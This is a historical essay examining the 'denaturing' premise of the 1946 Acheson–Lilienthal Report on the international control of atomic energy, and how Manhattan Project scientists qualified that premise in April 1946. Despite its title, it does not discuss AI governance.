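# Denaturing in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report: a failed technical premise and its lessons for early AI governance

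## The 1946 report and the science it rested on

In March 1946 five consultants to the United States Department of State proposed that an international body should own and run every dangerous branch of atomic energy, and that nations and companies should be free to pursue the rest. Historians usually call their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the chairmen of the two groups behind it. The consultants separated dangerous from safe work partly because they believed that engineers could alter, or "denature", uranium and plutonium, the materials of the first atomic bombs, so that they would still fuel a reactor but could not readily be used in weapons. Much of the freedom the plan offered nations depended on that claim.

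### Who wrote it, and for whom

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and that winter it was still the only country that had such weapons. On 15 November President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against the new weapon and that no nation could keep a monopoly on it. A month later the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow, where the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting most of their proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946.

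The American delegate to that commission would need a plan to present. On 7 January the Secretary of State, James F. Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the matter. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led American science policy during the war; General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb; and John J. McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. At their first meeting they agreed that they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and that it should be drafted by people who could give it most of their time.

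So on 23 January they appointed a board of consultants. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who also headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. The other members were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Harry Winne, who was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric; Charles Thomas, a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto; and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while its staff designed the bomb. Oppenheimer was the board's expert on physics, and the Department of Energy's historians credit him with the plan's central idea. Summerscales (2026) calls him the plan's primary author in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

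The five men worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and questioned scientists, engineers and geologists. They dated their text 16 March, and Acheson's committee sent it to Byrnes the next day. The Department of State made it public on 28 March, according to its press notice of the following month, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Byrnes offered it as a basis for discussion, not as policy. The consultants called it "a place to begin" and warned that secrecy had kept some of the facts they relied on out of print. Outside readers in 1946 therefore had to take part of the physics on trust.

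### Why not a ban with inspectors?

The consultants started from the obvious remedy, which was for nations to outlaw atomic weapons and for an international agency to send inspectors to check compliance. They unanimously rejected it, and denaturing entered the plan as part of the alternative.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report started from the premise that peaceful and military work on atomic energy share most of their steps. Both need uranium mines, refineries and large plants. Under a ban on weapons alone, a nation that ran a reactor for power would also be making plutonium, and only its promise would keep it from using the plutonium in a bomb. Because running the reactor would be legal, an inspector would have to judge what the owners meant to do.

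Barnard and colleagues thought this hopeless in practice. They cited an estimate, without showing the calculation, that a single uranium-separation plant of one type then in use would need 300 inspectors if it were under national control. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably students worked. Few able people would want the job, which the consultants compared to service in the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did nothing but inspect would also fall behind the science, so they could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

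The Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave even more weight to the political problems with inspection. It argued that every inspection would challenge a government's good faith in front of its own citizens. Fear of violations would also lead to violations, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start its own secret programme.

The consultants' solution was to change what the law forbids. If only an international agency could mine uranium, the existence of any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. They called such a mine a "red light". The plan kept inspection, which they described as vital, but gave inspectors the much smaller job of finding things that should not exist at all.

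### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants named the agency the Atomic Development Authority and placed it under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's workable deposits of uranium and of thorium, a related metal. It would run the refineries, the plants that separate uranium and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives, because the consultants expected an agency that only policed others to lose touch with the field. Nations, universities and companies could do the remaining work, including medical research and some kinds of power generation, partly with denatured material leased from the Authority under licence.

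Nothing in this would physically stop a determined state. The consultants conceded that the Authority could never defend a plant against the host country's army. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would alarm all the others and gain no lead over them. The standard they set was that danger signals should leave other nations time to respond. Arms-control writers now call this "timely warning", meaning that a violation is detected early enough for other states to act before a weapon exists.

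Denaturing could therefore be useful without making weapons impossible, provided it made the path from licensed fuel to a bomb long and conspicuous. If it did not, the consultants would have to either give the Authority nearly everything, which they feared would seem too much to give up for security, or leave bomb material in national hands, the arrangement they had just rejected.

No government ever put the plan into effect. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it, and in the Department of Energy's judgement, the proposal had no prospect of adoption by early 1947. The plan failed diplomatically before anyone had to test whether its physics was right.

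### Isotopes, fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons, surrounded by electrons. The number of protons determines which element it is (92 for uranium, 94 for plutonium). It also fixes the number of electrons in a neutral atom, and the electrons determine its chemistry. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146 (the number in the name is the total of protons and neutrons). Both isotopes dissolve in the same acids and form the same compounds, but their nuclei behave very differently.

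When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases roughly fifty million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom, along with two or three neutrons. Each of those neutrons may split another nucleus, be absorbed without splitting one, or escape from the material. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, it runs at a steady rate, which is how a reactor works. If *k* is above 1, a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation, so with *k* = 2 the twentieth generation has about a million. A bomb needs this growth to go far before the energy released blows the material apart.

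Materials that can sustain a chain reaction are called fissile. The important ones are uranium-235, plutonium-239 and uranium-233. Only uranium-235 occurs in nature in useful amounts, and it is scarce. Natural uranium is 0.72 percent uranium-235 and over 99 percent uranium-238, according to LibreTexts' *The Manhattan Project Labs and Fuel*. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron hits it, and even then it more often slows the neutron down or absorbs it. These losses rule out an explosion in natural uranium.

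A reactor can run on uranium with a low share of uranium-235 because engineers surround the fuel with a material, such as graphite or water, that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons are far better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235. Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction with very pure graphite but not with ordinary water, and most power reactors today use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. A bomb needs a much higher share because its chain reaction must happen too fast for neutrons to be slowed down first. Under a convention adopted after 1946, uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is classed as low-enriched, and uranium with 20 percent or more as highly enriched.

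Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes have the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. They differ in mass by three units in 238, a little over 1 percent, and the Department of Energy explains that the wartime separation methods all sought to exploit this difference. Each pass shifts the mixture only slightly, so a plant has to repeat the step many times. The consultants described the Oak Ridge plants as huge and extremely bulky, and said they used enormous amounts of power, but cautioned that this was "not a law of nature".

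Using plutonium avoids the need for enrichment. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which decays in two steps over several days into plutonium-239. (Thorium in a reactor becomes uranium-233 in a similar way, which is why the consultants wanted the Authority to control thorium too.) Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can extract plutonium from used fuel without separating isotopes, as the Manhattan Project did at Hanford, in Washington State. If the plutonium stays in the reactor, some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which cannot be separated chemically from the plutonium-239.

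### What denaturing means

Denaturing was meant to safeguard a bomb material by mixing in something that is hard to separate from it. The word was already familiar from industrial alcohol, which manufacturers make undrinkable with an additive that leaves it fit to burn. The additive for a bomb material has to be another isotope of the same element, since a chemist could remove anything else. Twelve scientists connected with the Manhattan Project responded to public confusion about the idea in the Department of State's April press notice. They explained that the added isotope has the same chemical properties as the explosive, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove it. The denaturant is uranium-238 for uranium-235 and plutonium-240 for plutonium-239.

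Denaturing relies on the fact that reactors and bombs require different things of their material. A reactor has to hold *k* at 1 and can run slowly, while a bomb has to push *k* well above 1 and finish reacting almost at once. An isotope that is acceptable in a reactor might therefore ruin a bomb. How badly it would do so depends on the element, and may differ between uranium and plutonium.

### How much anyone knew in 1946

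The science was very new. Physicists had discovered fission only near the end of 1938, and AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* reports that nobody had anticipated it. The first man-made chain reaction took place in Chicago in December 1942. The first weapon test followed in New Mexico in July 1945, eight months before the consultants signed their text. By March 1946 there had been only three nuclear explosions, that test and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and none had used denatured material. No power reactor existed either. The consultants themselves noted that the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium, ran too cool to generate electricity.

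The Acheson–Lilienthal Report anticipated the question of how a treaty could rest on a science that was changing so fast. It answered that the field had "firm anchor points" and that a system of control needed to hold good only for the next decade or two. The most important anchor point was that atomic explosives have to start from uranium, with thorium as a possible supplement, and this has held up well. Some of the report's other judgements did not hold up as well. It said that fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, would not be possible on earth for the foreseeable future. It meant self-sustaining reactions like the sun's, but in November 1952 the United States released fusion energy on an enormous scale in a bomb. The report also expected rich uranium ore to be confined to a few special geological settings, but Summerscales reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found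 enough of it elsewhere to make control of the mines unworkable.

Barnard and colleagues claimed to know much less about weapons. They wrote that the art was "in its infancy" and that they were "quite ignorant of the possibilities". That admission fits poorly with the hope they placed in denaturing. Calling a material unfit for bombs is a claim about every bomb a capable state might design, including designs nobody had yet thought of, and this was the subject the consultants knew least about. They had to assume that the added isotope would leave the fuel useful, that it would spoil the material for weapons, and that removing it would take a violator long enough for other nations to notice and act.

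## What the report called safe, and what depended on denaturing

The five consultants thought the plan might fail if the Atomic Development Authority controlled all atomic work, although this would have been the simplest way to keep bomb material out of national hands. In Chapter V of the Department of State's published text, where they sorted atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous", they wrote that a total monopoly would be "hard to live under". It would disrupt how American industry worked, and people who resented its restrictions might in time stop supporting the security purpose behind them. It would also cause, in a milder form, some of the suspicion and deceit that the consultants expected from a ban enforced by inspectors.

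Barnard and colleagues also saw benefits in leaving work open to nations. They thought the fields that nations could safely enter were among the most promising for useful results in the near future. Competition in these fields would keep the Authority's experts in touch with outside scientists and counteract bureaucratic inbreeding. They also considered contact with national laboratories a safeguard, because it would make the Authority less likely to miss a dangerous discovery.

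### The test for danger and the grounds for safety

The consultants considered work safe only if, with minimal supervision and regardless of its operators' intentions, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons". Inspectors would therefore not have to judge motives.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve any one of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and in sufficient quantity, or using those materials to make a weapon. Mining uranium therefore counted as dangerous, even though a country would still need large plants to make a bomb. A weapons factory counted as dangerous even if somebody else controlled the fissile material. A reactor that did not make bomb material was also dangerous if minor changes in its operation would allow it to.

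Read strictly, this test would catch nearly every reactor, since reactors run on fissile material. The consultants made room for some of them on grounds of quantity and quality. An installation might hold and produce too little material to matter for a weapon, or its material might be denatured. They combined these grounds into a graded rule:

- An installation whose material was both denatured and too little for a bomb was safe, provided it did not make large quantities of suitable material itself.
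- An installation whose material was either small in amount or denatured might be safe, with some supervision.
- An installation that used or made large amounts of material "not denatured, or not necessarily denatured" was dangerous.

In this chapter, the consultants wrote that engineers could denature both uranium and plutonium, and that either would then work in reactors with no essential loss of effectiveness. They did not state how much denaturant either element would need.

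### Three safe activities and four dangerous ones

Tracers were the clearest case. A tracer is a radioactive substance that researchers add to a material or a living body and track by its radiation. The consultants saw no safety reason to restrict the use of tracers.

Small research reactors, the next category, would run on denatured uranium-235 or plutonium, at a power too low to make much new fissile material but high enough to give scientists neutrons and gamma rays of unmatched intensity. Laboratories could also use them to make radioactive materials that decay too quickly to be worth shipping from a distant plant. Barnard and colleagues sketched a licensing scheme in which the builders would submit a design to the Authority and lease their fuel from it. The Authority's own researchers would visit from time to time and also act as inspectors. The consultants thought that even a dozen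 or more such reactors in one country would make too little fissile material to be a real danger.

The report classed power reactors as safe, though it called them "more marginal from the standpoint of safety". These large reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, would also burn denatured uranium-235 or plutonium. Apart from the fuel, they were to contain no uranium or thorium, so that they would use up fissile material without making more. The report suggested building the structure from iron or lead, fixed permanently in place so that an operator could not swap in uranium. The Authority would review each design and send staff to the plant frequently.

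A government that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, separate the fissile material from the denaturant and set up plants to make weapons. The consultants estimated that turning one reactor's material into a few weapons might take two or three years.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report valued the safe plants because they would let nations and companies into the power business. It suggests that countries might bid against one another for these plants, with those short of coal, oil and water power offering the most. The Authority's own power-producing plants would have to go wherever the strategic balance between nations required.

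Four activities were dangerous for nations to carry on:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium by any method then known
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research and development on atomic explosives

Only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors. The consultants estimated that the dangerous plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors. They did not show the calculation, but the ratio is roughly what one would expect for plutonium fuel. A reactor built to make plutonium yields close to one plutonium nucleus for each uranium-235 nucleus it splits, and the two release similar amounts of energy when split. If atomic power grew large, about half of it would therefore be an international monopoly and about half would be open to competition.

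### A line that would move

The consultants claimed that denatured material would not readily lend itself to explosives, and that it could not be used by any method then known unless someone removed the denaturant. Removing it was possible, but would take a large effort, considerable engineering skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. This is a weaker claim than the one in Sokolski's (2025) *Early International Nuclear Controls*, which summarises denaturing as a process that leaves uranium and plutonium "useless to make bombs".

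The consultants were less certain about whether a more advanced weapon could use the material without removing the denaturant. They called such a development "dubious" and said that it would certainly demand a very major scientific effort. A paragraph later, they allowed that developments that did not seem impossible in principle might change the situation. These hedges matter more than the ones about removal, because the consultants had allowed for the time and special plant needed to remove the denaturant, and a violator whose weapon worked with it left in would need neither.

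The consultants treated the uncertainty about denaturing as one example of a general problem. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency could deserve confidence only if it was able to keep re-examining that line. They wanted the Authority's charter to name the clear cases on each side and provide a way to redraw the line between them. They did not settle who would redraw it. Member nations might have to approve some changes, a United Nations body such as the Security Council might approve others, and the Authority's administrators might decide the rest.

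Barnard and colleagues also asked how the Authority could withdraw an activity classed as safe from national hands if a discovery showed it to be dangerous. They called such difficulties manageable but offered no procedure, though the plan needed one most in this case. Few governments would object if the Authority opened up work it had reserved for itself, but closing an open field would mean taking power stations away from countries that had built them and come to rely on their electricity.

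### Danger signals and time to act

Power reactors did not really meet the chapter's own standard of being physically incapable of contributing to weapons if a government could turn their fuel into weapons in two or three years. The consultants could call them safe only by relying on timely warning.

A warning is timely only if it is clear and leaves governments enough time to act. The consultants, with public opinion in mind, wanted signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because governments would argue over what an ambiguous one meant. Even a clear signal would come too late if it arrived only a few days before the first bomb. Sokolski reads the report as putting the warning time at many months, based on the consultants' estimate that a country that seized the Authority's plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war.

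Denaturing was supposed to provide both. A country with a licensed power reactor would not need an isotope separation plant, so building one would be a clear signal, and it would also be slow. In its April statement, the State Department (1946) estimated that building and running such plants would take one to three years, which suggests that removing the denaturant accounted for much of the two or three years the consultants had allowed.

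The estimate for seized plants also depended on denaturing, though less obviously. It assumed that the Authority would take several precautions in its operations. One, in the Department of State's text, was to keep its own stocks, as far as practicable, denatured or too dilute for bombs. If denaturing did not work, a government that seized those stocks might be closer to a weapon than the consultants had supposed.

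### What survives if denaturing fails

If no added isotope can keep uranium or plutonium out of weapons for long enough to matter, the graded rule loses one of its two grounds. Small amounts of material can still be safe with some supervision, but large amounts become dangerous whatever their composition. The table shows the result for all seven activities.

| Activity | Class in 1946 | Reason for the class | Class if denaturing fails |
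|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tracers | Safe | Tracers do not supply bomb material | Safe |
| Small research reactors | Safe | Little material, and denatured | Safe with supervision and a limit on each country's total fuel |
| Nationally owned power reactors | Safe, but marginal | Denatured fuel, no new fissile material, supervision | Dangerous |
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Dangerous | Supplies raw material | Dangerous |
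| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces bomb material | Dangerous |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | Produces bomb material | Dangerous |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps to turn material into weapons | Dangerous |

The limit on research reactors is an inference from the consultants' argument; they did not propose it. They wrote that even if a country pooled the material from many small reactors, it would have no practical way to make weapons. Small quantities no longer offer protection once they are pooled, so this claim must depend on the fuel being denatured. Their remark about a dozen reactors in one country does not show that pooling would be safe without denaturing, because it covered only the new material the reactors would make, not the fuel they already held. Without denaturing, the Authority would have to count fuel across a whole country.

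Without denaturing, the power reactors could not be called safe on the basis of quantity, because the consultants estimated that a single one would contain enough material for a small number of weapons. By their reasoning, closer supervision would not make the reactors safe either, because the consultants had begun by rejecting a system in which nations held bomb material under inspection.

The other obstacles the report listed are real but weaker. A government could secretly build its weapons plants before it touched the reactor. It would need to shut down the reactor and clean the fuel only if it took fuel already in use. The reactors would need fresh fuel from time to time, and a government could take that fuel before loading it. For new fuel, the denaturant was the main technical barrier.

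Moving power reactors into the dangerous class would have given the Authority the half of the industry that the consultants had meant to leave open. Nations would still have kept some of the business, because the Department of State's text allows the Authority to hand over electricity where it leaves the plant, for each country to distribute and sell as it chose. Research, which Barnard and colleagues thought offered nations and companies their greatest opportunities, would also have stayed largely open. Even so, the result would have been much closer to the monopoly that they feared nobody would tolerate.

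The timetable gave some protection against this mistake. According to the transition section of the Department of State's text, the Authority should permit tracers and small laboratory reactors, which did not depend on denaturing, from its earliest days. Power reactors had to wait several years until the Authority had stockpiled enough denatured fuel. The consultants called this delay fortunate because it left time to study how to keep such reactors safe. A failure of denaturing might therefore have been discovered before any country owned a licensed power reactor, though perhaps not before governments had accepted the treaty expecting to get one.

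### Did they trust plutonium made in power reactors?

According to a common but different account of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's mistake, the consultants classed power reactors as safe because they believed that the plutonium those reactors made would come out already denatured. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's 2021 lecture *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* gives this account, in which the consultants presumed that plutonium-240 and plutonium-242 would build up in the fuel until the plutonium was useless for weapons.

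The 1946 text does not support this. Its list of dangerous activities includes the operation of "the various types of reactors for making plutonium", with no exception for those that also generate power. Barnard and colleagues' example of something inspectors could not make safe was a reactor that a nation ran for heat or power while it also produced plutonium. They also assigned the making of denatured plutonium to the Authority's production plants, which they thought might be the most dangerous operations of all. They wanted fixed iron or lead inside the power reactors they were willing to license, so that these reactors would make no new fissile material.

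The words "not necessarily denatured" in the graded rule support the same conclusion. An operator who removes the fuel early gets plutonium with less plutonium-240. The owners of a national reactor that would normally produce denatured plutonium could therefore make purer plutonium whenever they chose, and the rule classes such a reactor as dangerous.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's lecture itself contains some of this evidence, since it lists reactors optimised to make plutonium among the dangerous activities and quotes the passage about the national power reactor. *Attempts to Reduce the Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power* (Miller, 2001) comes closer to the 1946 text. It describes the report as deeming plutonium and highly enriched uranium dangerous, along with the technologies for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel. But it omits the exception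 on which the plan depended, which was that the consultants were prepared to lease plutonium to nations once it was denatured.

The confusion may come partly from an omission in the chapter. The consultants said that a reactor burning denatured uranium-235 would make no further fissile material as long as it held no additional uranium or thorium. But the denaturant for uranium-235 is uranium-238, some of which would become plutonium in the reactor, and the chapter does not mention this. A reactor burning plutonium could more easily avoid making new fissile material, although some of the plutonium-240 in its fuel would absorb neutrons and become plutonium-241, which is also fissile.

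The consultants' error was therefore narrower than the common account implies, but almost as serious. They proposed that an international Authority make plutonium, denature it and lease it to nations as fuel, rather than let nations make it on a large scale themselves. Most power reactors today run on uranium that is more than 90 percent uranium-238, and they make plutonium whenever they operate. Under the report's rule, the Authority would probably have had to own these reactors.

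## How the claim was questioned and corrected in 1946

On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the consultants' plan, the Department of State released a statement on denaturing by twelve Manhattan Project scientists. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had helped to write the plan. The scientists still supported it, but they conceded that some denatured materials could still be used to make a weaker bomb. They also warned against counting on denaturing to provide even a year's delay, unless other nations could be reasonably sure that no separation plant already existed.

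### Where the idea came from

The claim traces back to Oppenheimer, though not to a specific first memorandum or meeting. According to the historian Gregg Herken's notes for chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Oppenheimer originally argued that a government would have to reconvert denatured material before using it in weapons, and that this work would alert the Atomic Development Authority in time for countermeasures. This argument is mostly about warning, so it requires reconversion to be slow and easy to notice. It also assumes that a violator would have to reconvert the material.

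Herken cites a 1982 interview with the physicist Isidor Rabi here, so part of his account may rest on a 36-year-old memory. He also credits Oppenheimer with making the case for denaturing, which doesn't mean Oppenheimer had the idea first. Many people on the Manhattan Project could have thought of it, because denaturing uranium means adding back uranium-238, which the engineers at Oak Ridge had spent the war removing.

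Thomas, who had been the wartime project's general adviser on chemistry, was the only scientist among the consultants besides Oppenheimer. Lilienthal, Barnard and Winne presumably had to rely on Oppenheimer and the scientists they questioned on their tour for the physics of weapons. Herken calls denaturing perhaps the weakest element of the plan and says Oppenheimer later acknowledged this, but gives no date for the admission.

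General Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, objected to the plan before it became public, though apparently for a different reason. Lilienthal and his colleagues dismissed his objections as "shallow". In Herken's view, they had not realised that Groves hoped to preserve American atomic supremacy through a monopoly on raw materials, a monopoly the plan would have handed to the Authority.

### How Congress and the press took it

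The consultants sent their report to the Secretary of State in secret, but somebody soon leaked it. In *Liminal 1946*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) describes the official publication as a response to the leak. He adds that Truman and Byrnes did not much like the plan, but that people took it for the position of the United States once it had appeared under the State Department's name. Groves accused the State Department of leaking the report to drum up public support. Acheson suspected Brien McMahon's Senate committee on atomic energy, which Oppenheimer had recently briefed.

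The consultants had expected their first readers to be officials with access to secret information, who could have asked Oppenheimer what the claim about denaturing meant. The leak put the report before newspaper readers, who had only the published sentences because the facts behind them were secret.

Herken reports in Brotherhood of the Bomb that even when Oppenheimer explained denaturing in person, at a congressional briefing, he baffled his listeners, who regretted that there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace. Herken places this at the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but Congress did not create that committee until August 1946, so he may mean the earlier briefing of McMahon's committee. The legislators do not seem to have disputed the physics, which they could hardly have done if they had not followed it.

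*Time* gave denaturing much more prominence than the consultants had. Its article, probably in the issue dated 8 April, quoted their claim that uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured. The magazine called this "cryptic statement" the "heart & soul" of the report and said that the plan's effectiveness depended on it. *Time* added that only a handful of insiders knew how denaturing worked, although scientists everywhere could guess.

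*Time* had noticed something important but overstated it. Denaturing affected only how much work the Authority could leave to nations and companies, and the Authority's monopoly did not depend on it. *Time* also wrote that the plan would distribute the "harmless" materials freely, whereas the consultants wanted the Authority to lease them under licence and keep visiting the reactors that used them. The quotation marks around "harmless" suggest that the writer had doubts, but a reader could easily have concluded that the government had found an additive that made uranium safe to hand around.

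The twelve scientists ended their statement with two points that they said had been challenged in public. The first was that no foreseeable method could release atomic energy without uranium as a raw material. The second was that denaturing could not by itself eliminate the danger of atomic war. The challenge to the second point implies that some people had argued, within two weeks of publication, that denaturing could eliminate the danger by itself.

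### The twelve scientists

According to the State Department (1946), Groves called the scientists together after consulting the department. He disliked the plan and had a motive to discredit it, but the scientists who signed the statement he obtained thought it "most probable" that denaturing would play a helpful part within the plan. Two of the five people who wrote the plan were among the signers.

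The group was well qualified to judge the claim. Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher, Hans Bethe and Oppenheimer had all worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, where Bethe ran the theoretical physics division. Manson Benedict headed a division of the company that had designed Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium. Arthur Compton, Farrington Daniels and Walter Zinn came from the Chicago laboratory that had developed the reactors and the science for making plutonium. Glenn Seaborg had helped to discover plutonium, and Frank Spedding's laboratory had worked out how to make uranium metal. Thomas was the chemist from Monsanto.

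The remaining signer, Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff, had worked on producing materials and on another enrichment plant. By April 1946 he headed the group that handled declassification.

All twelve still worked for the Manhattan Project, full time or as consultants, so they had access to the facts, but nobody independent of the project had reviewed the claim. The department said they had prepared "among other papers" a report that it could release without endangering security, so the public saw only part of what they wrote.

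### What they changed

The signers presented their statement as a clarification. They blamed the confusion on secrecy, which had kept the technical facts out of print, and pointed out that the consultants had never claimed denaturing alone could provide adequate safety. That was a fair defence, but there were real differences between the statement and what Barnard and colleagues had written in March.

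| Question | Consultants, March | Twelve scientists, April |
|---|---|---|
| Could a bomb use the material with the denaturant left in? | Not by any method then known | In some cases yes, but with much less effect |
| How long would it take to remove the denaturant and make bombs? | Perhaps two or three years to turn one reactor's material into a few weapons | Probably one to three years to build separation plants and process enough for a significant number of bombs; some months if the plants already existed |
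| Would the material still work in reactors? | Yes, with no essential loss of effectiveness | The effect differs from one material to another |
| How much is denaturing worth? | Enough to help make nationally owned power reactors safe | Probably helpful, but precise estimates need more technical information and experience |

The first row contains the most serious change. The consultants had treated the use of denatured material in a more advanced weapon as a doubtful future prospect. The twelve scientists conceded that in some cases a weapon could still be made from a denatured material, though it would be less effective "by a large factor". They did not make this depend on any future discovery. In those cases a violator could skip the separation plant, and other nations would lose the warning that Oppenheimer's argument relied on.

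A large reduction in effectiveness is also less reassuring than it may sound. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. A weapon with a tenth of that force would still equal about 1,500 tons, while the heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War weighed about ten tons. A general might well reject such a weapon if he could have a better one, but a government deciding whether to let its neighbour hold the fuel should compare it with the neighbour having no atomic bomb at all.

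The estimated delay of one to three years was close to what the consultants had allowed, but the scientists attached a condition to it. In the Department of State's text, they advised against relying on denaturing for "an interval of as much as a year" unless there was reasonable assurance that separation plants did not exist. Other nations could therefore count on the delay only if the Authority could first establish that nobody had secretly built such a plant. These plants would not need to be as big as those at Oak Ridge, which would presumably make them easier to hide.

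The condition caused difficulties even if no country cheated in advance. The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among nations, so a government that seized a separation plant on its own soil would already have the means to remove a denaturant. The scientists allowed only "some months" for that situation. This is hard to reconcile with the year or more that the consultants had expected a country to need after seizing the Authority's plants, although neither group said how many bombs it had in mind. The United States already had plants of the right type at Oak Ridge, so until it handed them over, denaturing would have delayed every other country much longer than it delayed the Americans.

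"Notes on Denaturing", an undated paper by Oppenheimer and others that Herken found in the Manhattan Project's files, may have gone further. As Herken quotes it in Brotherhood of the Bomb, it contains the same warning about a year but not the condition about plants. He may have shortened the sentence. But the wording also differs slightly from the published version, so the paper could be a draft or one of those that the group did not release. If the original had no condition, the scientists were blunter with the government than with the public.

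The statement's signers did not reclassify anything. They repeated that denaturing might widen the range of activities the Authority could license, and they called it valuable for the system's flexibility. They did not discuss whether a large power reactor was still safe in national hands if its fuel could make even a weak bomb, although that question followed directly from what they had conceded and concerned the part of the plan that depended most on denaturing.

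### Baruch and the United Nations

Bernard Baruch, who had to present the plan to the United Nations, showed little interest in technical advice. He told Vannevar Bush that he had decided to "drop the scientists" because he already knew all he wanted to know about the bomb: "It went boom and it killed millions of people." (The two bombs had killed far fewer.) In mid-May he met the Acheson–Lilienthal group to settle their differences, and Acheson left convinced that further meetings would be useless. Baruch got his revisions approved by threatening to resign. He did not exclude the scientists entirely, as a photograph reproduced by Wellerstein shows Oppenheimer at a commission meeting in October 1946.

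In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) reportedly said that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. If so, he was repeating the twelve scientists' message in its mildest form, blaming the public rather than the report.

The division of atomic work survived the correction. Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, which covered Baruch's presentation, found that his main proposals paraphrased the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, and described that plan as separating dangerous from "nondangerous" activities. Baruch may not have wanted to reopen the matter. According to Herken, Acheson and Lilienthal suspected that he really objected to the Authority because it would be an island of socialism in a capitalist world. Taking denaturing less seriously would have meant giving the Authority the power reactors as well, which would have made it larger.

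The negotiations soon centered on issues other than denaturing. According to Wellerstein, Baruch wanted punishments that no state could veto, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building its own. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing that the United States disarm first and that each state then police itself. His plan gave no international body a role in inspection or enforcement, so there would have been no Authority to denature fuel and lease it out. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight.

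In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to study their effect on ships, but nobody used the tests to try out denatured material. Denaturing could restrain only governments that got their fuel from the Authority. The Soviet Union was learning to do without that supply, and its first reactor began running on Christmas Day.

### Mistake, overstatement or secrecy?

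Barnard, Lilienthal and Winne depended on what others told them, so they may have got the physics wrong until the twelve scientists corrected it. Oppenheimer is less likely to have made that mistake. He had directed the design of the first bombs, and in July 1945 he had estimated how far a plutonium bomb might fall short of its full yield, so the idea of a weakened bomb cannot have been new to him. He signed the April statement 24 days after the date on the consultants' text, and no weapon test took place in between. The experts from Los Alamos and Oak Ridge may still have changed his mind at the meeting, and the papers the group held back might show whether they did.

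The documents fit better with an overstatement. The consultants made a weaker claim, that denatured materials "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives", and a stronger one, that no known method could use them for this unless someone removed the denaturant. When the twelve scientists restated the consultants' position, they quoted the weaker claim and left out the stronger one. Only the weaker claim is compatible with a bomb of much reduced power, unless "use" in the stronger one meant something like "use to good military effect". Oppenheimer may have meant that. A weapons designer would naturally have judged a material by the quality of the bomb it made, but the plan depended on whether the material could make a bomb at all.

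The consultants had a reason to prefer the stronger wording, because without denaturing they would have had to offer governments something much closer to the total monopoly they thought nobody would accept. This motive doesn't prove that they meant to deceive, and the doubts they printed alongside the claim are evidence that they didn't. They seem to have stated their hopes a little too firmly and put their reservations where few readers would give them the same weight.

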